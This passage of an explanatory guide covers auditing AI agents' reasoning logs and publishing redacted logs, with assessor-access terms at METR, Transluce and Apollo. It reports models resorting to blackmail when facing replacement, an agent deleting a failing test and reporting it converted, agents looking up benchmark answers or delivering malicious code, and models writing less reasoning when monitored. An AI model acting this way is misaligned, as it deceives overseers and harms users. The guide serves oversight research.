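where $p(a)$ is the share of continuations that end in answer $a$ without the sentence, and $q(a)$ is the share with it. If the sentence makes no difference, $D = 0$. If it raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 90% and there is only one wrong answer, then

$$D = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.51$$

Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects. Calculations mattered less, often because an earlier plan had already made them likely. Calculations had appeared more important under an older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer. Bogdan and colleagues also tried two methods based on the model's internal attention, but the results correlated only weakly with those from the re-runs, with rank correlations of about 0.2.

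Deleting a sentence once may not remove its content for good, because the model can write the same thing again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore deleted a sentence's content repeatedly until it stopped reappearing, and counted the deletions. They studied a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail when facing replacement. The models' reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations," which reads like a confession of motive.

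The sentences about self-preservation stopped reappearing after one to four deletions, and removing them hardly changed what the models did. The divergence was between about 0.001 and 0.003, which corresponds to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points for an action that occurs half the time. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had larger effects. Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation doesn't meaningfully drive the blackmail in these scenarios.

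The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that *writing* about self-preservation had little effect. Whatever in the model or the prompt produced those sentences may also have influenced the decision independently of them. An auditor could test this by removing the threat of replacement from the scenario.

Another experiment in *Thought Branches* shows that an influence can work this way. Macar and colleagues collected a model's reasoning traces for 40 exam questions. In each trace, the model gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint and never mentioned the hint. They copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many decisions in the reasoning, such as whether to go back and check.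 The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

Handwritten edits can make a sentence look less important than it is. When Macar and colleagues inserted their own sentences to discourage blackmail, the sentences had almost no overall effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point reduced blackmail much more, and some kinds eliminated it.

Auditors can't tell how much each step affected the answer by reading the log. Du and colleagues give the example of two sentences from one trace. In the first, the model suspects an error in how it set up a geometry problem, and in the second, an error in the coordinates of a point. They look equally important, but the first had no effect on the answer, while the second raised the probability of the model's eventual answer from 52% to 94%. Only about 2% of the steps in their main test had a large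 effect. The best of four LLM judges scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. None of the judges had more than 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better.

A step with no measured effect may still be necessary. If a model would have written a calculation anyway, the calculation doesn't change the probability of the answer, although the model may need it to reach that answer.

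These methods take a lot of compute. An average trace in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences, and analysing it could take more than 14,000 continuations. The methods also require raw reasoning that the auditor can cut off and continue, so in practice they need an open-weight model or special access. With most commercial models, an auditor can change only what the agent reads, as Järviniemi and colleagues did.

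### What incomplete reasoning can still show

A reasoning trace can be useful evidence even if it leaves out important influences. Suppose a hint influences half of all runs, and the model mentions it in 20% of those runs and 1% of the others. If the trace mentions the hint, the probability that the hint had an influence is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = 95\%$$

If the trace doesn't mention it, the probability falls only from 50% to 45%. An auditor can therefore learn a lot from a trace that admits it, but very little from one that doesn't mention it. An admission is weaker evidence if models often cite reasons that had no effect, as they seem to have done in the blackmail scenario.

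An agent's reasoning can also reveal facts about its work that its report leaves out. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent that had to update a set of software tests. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but its report to the user marked the tests as converted. An auditor can confirm the removal in the files and see that the report was misleading without knowing why the agent removed the test.

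The case for reading a model's reasoning is strongest when the task is too hard to do without it. If a model has to write down intermediate steps to reach an answer, it must use information from at least some of them. Consistent with this, Du and colleagues found that responses to easy maths questions often contained no step that mattered, but responses to the hardest ones almost always contained at least one. Järviniemi and colleagues, who are cautious about relying on the model's own words, still call the reasoning "crucial" to understanding the incident at all.

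Models can do more and more without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes UK AISI tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong maths-competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI links this ability to better base models and some changes in architecture, and expects reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. An auditor who argues that an agent must have written something down should therefore check what the current model can do without writing.

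### When an agent suspects a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well monitors can catch a particular AI system. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than expected. One concern is that models often suspect they are being tested. In a test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told about a monitor.

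An agent's suspicion that it is in a test can distort the results in either direction. It may do things to people it thinks are simulated that it would refuse to do to real people, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. It may also behave better than usual because it thinks someone is testing its conduct, and so look safer than it is.

Järviniemi and colleagues met both problems when they ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate might be different in a real exercise. Anthropic's newer models also suspected that their conduct was being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently attribute the improvement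 to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on this point.

The number of runs in which a model mentions a test isn't a reliable measure of how often it suspects one. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of its conduct in 45% of its answers. The question itself may have prompted the idea, so the true rate of suspicion is uncertain.

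Even a good measure of a model's suspicion that it is being tested wouldn't show how that suspicion affects its behaviour. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal states, to look for awareness of testing in Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, a judge concluded that this awareness had shaped a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

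In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), telling agents only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their results. Telling them what the test was measuring improved their results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. All six models also did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so it isn't safe to assume that agents always behave better when they are being tested.

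*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect. Adding one line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of runs. Cheating by Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single environment. They may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's results, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

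An operator who plants forecasts in search results to test the revenue system faces the same problem. If the agents label every forecast, they may do so partly because the planted figures look like a test. The operator could run the test again with figures from ordinary past tasks and compare how often the agents label the forecasts each time.

### How readers go wrong

*Hindsight* makes a mistake look more obvious than it was. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. An auditor who knows this may treat every sign of a real system in the log as proof that the agent knew it was real. A fairer question is what the agent could reasonably have concluded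 at each step from the evidence it had. To check for hindsight, the auditor can show the log up to the step in question to a second reader who doesn't know the outcome, and ask what the agent should do next.

Reasoning traces often read like a person thinking aloud, but they may not show why a model acted. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models that departed from a source text they were supposed to follow. Claude Sonnet usually argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it, while GPT-4o usually discussed the document's structure without mentioning the departure. The paper concludes that the two models had "qualitatively different reasoning mechanisms". Their written reasoning differed, but both models might have departed from the source for the same reason. A better test would change how reliable the source appears and check whether each model's output changes.

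Attributing an intention to a group goes further beyond the evidence than attributing one to a single agent. In the revenue run, four agents helped produce an answer that presented a forecast as fact, but the log does not show that they concealed it together. The Search agent disclosed the forecast, and the Calculation and Review agents never received the note. To show a shared plan, the auditor would need a message or file in which an agent proposed it, evidence that the others read the proposal, and signs that they acted differently because of it.

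Similar behaviour by several agents is weak evidence of a shared plan, especially if they run on the same model with the same instructions. If each of five sub-agents independently omits a caveat 80% of the time, all five will omit it in about 33% of runs ($0.8^5$), even if they never communicate.

The table gives some overstated findings and more accurate versions.

| Overstated | Accurate |
|---|---|
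| The lead agent hid the forecast to make the answer look more certain. | The lead agent left the forecast note out of its assignment to the Calculation agent. Its reasoning doesn't mention making the answer look more certain. |
| The lead agent dropped the note because it thought the Calculation agent didn't need it. | The lead agent wrote that the Calculation agent needed only the figures. In re-runs, removing the word limit had a much larger effect than contradicting this reason. |
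| The agents conspired to present a forecast as fact. | The answer presented a forecast as fact. No logged message proposes this, and two of the four agents never received the forecast note. |
| Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the developer was simulated. | Mythos 5 wrote that the developer was simulated. In simulated re-runs, it also attacked when its context indicated that the developer was real. |
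| The models resorted to blackmail to save themselves. | The models wrote about self-preservation before the blackmail. Removing those sentences had little effect, and the experiment didn't test other ways in which the threat of replacement might matter. |
| Opus 5.5 is safe, because it never attacked. | Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code to outsiders in 100 kinds of simulated exercise. It may have behaved differently because it suspected a test. |

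## Deciding what to publish and judging what others publish

People outside a company can check a finding about its agents only if they can see some of the evidence. A company that has audited its own system therefore has to decide which logs to release, and to whom. Releasing more logs makes the findings easier to check, but logs may contain customers' personal data, working passwords, or answers to tests that other people still use.

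### Four forms of release

An operator can publish selected excerpts, a random sample of runs, or all its logs. It can also give named assessors full access and let them report what they find.

*Selected excerpts* can show that something happened. One genuine excerpt from the revenue run, covering the Search agent's reply and the hand-off, would show that the lead agent once dropped a forecast note. Excerpts can't show that a fault is rare. Suppose the lead agent drops caveats in 30% of 1,000 runs. Three random runs would all be free of the fault about 34% of the time ($0.7^3$), so three fault-free runs would be weak evidence of a good system. If the operator picked them, they would be no evidence, because the operator could pick from 700 fault-free runs.

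A *random sample* lets readers estimate a rate, provided the operator draws it only once. If 6% of runs contain a fault, a sample of 20 has a 29% chance of containing none. An operator that quietly drew five samples would have about an 82% chance of getting at least one clean sample to publish. To rule this out, the operator can publish a numbered list of its runs with a hash of each log, then name a future public event, such as a lottery draw, whose result a program will use to pick the runs. Readers would then notice if the operator changed a log or drew a second sample, but not if it had left runs off the list.

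Readers who have *all the logs* can look for rare faults and ask questions the publisher never considered. *Named assessors* may see material the operator can't make public, and may be able to run the system themselves. Everyone else then depends on the assessors' judgement and on what the operator lets them publish.

| Release | What readers can establish | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
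| Selected excerpts | That an event occurred | That the excerpt is genuine and the rest of the run doesn't change its meaning |
| Random sample | Roughly how common a fault is | That the list of runs was complete |
| All logs | Rare faults and answers to new questions | That the recorder missed nothing important |
| Named assessors | The conclusions, and whatever evidence the assessors may publish | The assessors, and that they saw what they needed |

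### What published logs have revealed

The largest of these releases is possible when tests involve no real customers. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. They shared all the logs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The runs cost about $40,000, and other researchers can study the same behaviour without paying to repeat them.

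One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 60 years of full-time work to read 2.5 billion tokens, although much of the text is probably repeated. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent to search the logs from four of the benchmarks. They found that some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, and looked up the answer instead of solving the task. In flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong credit card. The team discovered only after paying for the runs that one agent design for the airline test had benefited from leaked test data, and they removed that design from their analysis.

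The logs also showed one reason some scores were too low. On one benchmark, where agents are told not to guess, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but declined to answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient.

Kapoor and colleagues found these faults in their own data, so the results are better evidence for reading logs than for publishing them. Publishing the logs lets sceptics check whether an agent looked up the answer, and lets others examine the five benchmarks that this analysis left out.

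### Reasons to withhold a log

Personal data is the most common problem when publishing logs from a system with real users. An agent that drafts emails may have read messages from people who never agreed to the agent's use or to having their messages published. Removing names isn't always enough, because a job title, a town and a date can together identify someone.

*Credentials* include passwords, access keys and the tokens that keep an agent logged in. The same key may appear in a command, in an error message and in another agent's copy of that message. Before releasing anything, it is safest to cancel every key the agents could read, because a search for known keys may miss one.

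*Security details* can help an attacker. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A vulnerability must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, attackers must be able to use it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and a specific technical fix must be feasible. Transluce tells the developer about vulnerabilities before telling the public, much as traditional cybersecurity researchers do. Most of the problems it finds are behavioural flaws. By this distinction, an operator would have a good reason to withhold the steps an agent used to break into a server, at least until someone has repaired the server, but couldn't give the same reason for hiding a dropped forecast note.

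Published logs can ruin a benchmark by leaking its test answers. The agents that looked up answers on Hugging Face could have found them in published logs too. A publisher can put the logs in an encrypted archive and post the password beside it, which keeps the text out of ordinary search results without excluding human readers. An agent that finds the page can still use the password, so the publisher should keep some test questions private.

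Companies have a commercial reason to withhold logs, because competitors can train models on them, a practice called *distillation*. This is a stronger argument against releasing every log than against releasing a sample. Competitors want as much training text as possible, but readers who want to estimate a rate gain less from each extra log, since quadrupling the sample only halves the margin of error. A random sample of 60 logs out of 1,000 gives readers a rough but usable estimate while releasing only about 6% of the text.

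These reasons can all be genuine, but an operator can also use any of them to hide an embarrassing result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents access for outside assessors as an answer. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives assessors deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

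In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues for publishing the evidence itself. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an assessor could confirm or reject. A financial auditor's signature is useful to people who never see the accounts because auditors apply known standards. An AI assessor has to rely much more on personal judgement, which other researchers can't test or improve without seeing the evidence behind it. The argument is weaker for a narrow factual question, such as whether the lead agent received the forecast note, which a trusted assessor could answer in one sentence.

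### The terms on which assessors get access

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories defined in advance, but it also decides which information falls into them.

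A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and Goodfire examines models' internal workings. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
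| Team or length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to internal risk assessment teams | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected tests and many past transcripts | Selected models and checkpoints, with related training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What the company can have removed | Information in agreed categories | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
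| What the assessor can disclose about the limits | Whether findings depended significantly on redacted information | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI covers the computing costs but pays Transluce nothing, approves the individual staff members and sees the report before publication. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce has access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about it, so the public report would have to omit the worst behaviour if it occurred in that model.

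Under Apollo Research's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain an assessment's conditions and limits "meta-transparency", and describes OpenAI's agreement to this as essential.

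Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before a report appears. Such a delay is reasonable while a security hole remains open, but without an end date it could let the company block publication. A report should therefore give both the date the company received it and the date it was published.

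OpenAI's pilot is much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself rejects the comparison to employee access. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors. By December 4, Apollo Research was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits might prevent a definite finding on whether models can act against users.

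Access to transcripts that the company selects has the same weakness as published excerpts. METR's planned assessment at OpenAI should be better in this respect. According to OpenAI's description, again quoted by Mowshowitz, METR can sample logs from the company's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run.

Assessors also need the means to read what they receive, because even with full access they can still read it fairly shallowly. In August 2026, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and, as Redwood Research notes, unusually high limits on using its models to analyse them. Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that the team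 couldn't have understood so much material without relying heavily on AI tools. According to Greenblatt, the models they used were about as capable as the agents under investigation.

### What a redaction statement adds

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report on the Hugging Face incident, opens by stating that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) makes the same statement about Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

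METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

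Without the disclosure, readers might assume they could check the reasoning behind these conclusions. The disclosure corrects that assumption but can't replace the evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

An operator can also ask an outsider to check the redactions. In a review published in March, METR (2026) read the complete version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in the public version. A small operator could ask one trusted reader to compare the full and redacted versions of each log and state whether the redactions hide any fault.

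### Preparing logs for release

The operator should begin with a statement of how it selected the runs. For the revenue system it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| All runs in the period | 1,000, from October 1 to 31, 2026 |
| Excluded before the draw | None |
| Random draw | 60 runs, picked by a program using the lottery result of November 4 |
| Withheld after the draw | 5, because of customers' personal data; identifiers listed |
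| Added by hand | revenue-017, after a user complained |
| Re-runs | 80 from one checkpoint in revenue-017, all published |

The operator shouldn't replace the five withheld runs with others. If readers find a dropped caveat in 6 of the 55 published logs, the number in the full sample is between 6 and 11, or 10% to 18% of the 60. This range accounts only for the missing logs, and sampling error adds further uncertainty. The run added by hand doesn't count towards the rate.

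Next, the operator removes sensitive text and leaves a visible mark in each place. The mark should state what type of information was removed and why. It should also show that the operator made the cut, because a reader might otherwise think the agent had received a shortened message. The same person or figure needs the same label in every agent's history, so that readers can follow it across messages.

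Even a small redaction breaks the hash chain described earlier, because the published entry no longer produces the recorded hash. The recorder can avoid this by hashing each field separately. For field $j$ of entry $i$, it picks a long random value $r_{ij}$ and computes

$$c_{ij} = H(r_{ij} \,\|\, f_{ij}), \qquad h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_{i1} \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, c_{in})$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the field's text. To publish the field, the operator releases $f_{ij}$ and $r_{ij}$. To withhold it, the operator releases only $c_{ij}$. Readers can check the chain in both cases. The random value matters because someone could otherwise hash every likely revenue figure until one matched.

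The operator should keep the run, agent and event identifiers in the log, along with the links between them. If an identifier contains a customer's name, the operator can replace the identifier, as long as it uses the same replacement everywhere. A removed event should keep its number and its place in the order. If the exact times are sensitive, the operator can shift them all by the same amount, which preserves the intervals.

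Statements in a published summary should keep their links to the events they came from. The operator can check these links before release to find claims that the redacted log no longer supports. If the summary mentions a forecast but the cited message now contains only a redaction mark, readers cannot check that claim against the log.

Finally, counterfactual runs should be published with the unchanged runs. For the revenue case, that means all 20 runs in each of the four conditions, with the checkpoint and the exact text of every change. If the operator published only one run in which the restored response led to a correct answer, readers wouldn't know that 4 of the 20 unchanged runs had also succeeded. The release should also include any exploratory runs, since they show how many changes the auditor tried. Every page or message in a counterfactual file should be labelled as counterfactual,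 because people may copy an excerpt and present it as something the agents did in real use.

### Two redactions of the revenue run

Suppose the revenue figures came from confidential documents, and the operator can publish neither figure. It could redact the run in either of these ways:

| Message | Preserves the evidence | Destroys the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Search agent's reply | "Revenue was FIGURE-1 in 2024 and FIGURE-2 in 2025. The 2025 figure is a forecast." | "Revenue was REDACTED in 2024 and REDACTED in 2025. REDACTED." |
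| Hand-off to the Calculation agent | "2024: FIGURE-1. 2025: FIGURE-2. Compute the growth rate." | "REDACTED. Compute the growth rate." |
| Calculation | (FIGURE-2 − FIGURE-1) / FIGURE-1 = RATE-1 | REDACTED |
| Answer to the user | "Revenue grew by RATE-1." | "Revenue grew by REDACTED." |

In the middle column, readers can see that the lead agent received FIGURE-2 with a forecast note and passed it on without one, and that the Calculation agent used the right formula. The operator has to hide the growth rate as well as the figures, because anyone who knew the 2024 revenue could work out the forecast from the 25% rate.

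Readers can't tell from the right-hand column whether the Search agent mentioned a forecast or whether the lead agent passed the note on. The operator may not have meant to hide this. A program that removes confidential financial forecasts could easily delete the sentence "The 2025 figure is a forecast", even though it gives no figure.

Inconsistent labels can do the same damage and are harder to notice. If the 2025 figure were labelled FIGURE-2 in the reply and FIGURE-5 in the hand-off, readers might think the lead agent had used a different source. Before release, the operator can give the redacted log to someone who doesn't know the finding and ask what went wrong. If that person can't find the dropped note but a reader of the original can, the redaction has removed too much.

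### Questions for judging a published log

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Who chose these runs, and from how many? | The total number of runs, and a draw that the publisher couldn't repeat until it liked the result |
| Did the agents write this text? | Verbatim messages, with a label on anything that a model or person shortened, including reasoning |
| What did each agent receive? | The exact text of every hand-off, and links showing which agent started which |
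| What is missing? | Event numbers without unexplained gaps, and redaction marks that give reasons |
| Who made the recording? | Software that the agents couldn't alter, and matching records from outside servers |
| Which system produced the runs? | The model version that answered and the software around it; Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers swap models behind the same name without notice |
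| Did these events happen in real use, in a test or in a re-run? | A label on every run, and as many unchanged runs as changed ones |
| Who could ask for cuts or a delay? | The terms of access, the refused requests, and a statement of whether the cuts affected the conclusions |
| Can this kind of log support the claim? | A random sample for a rate, repeated re-runs for a cause, and outside evidence that the answer was right or wrong |
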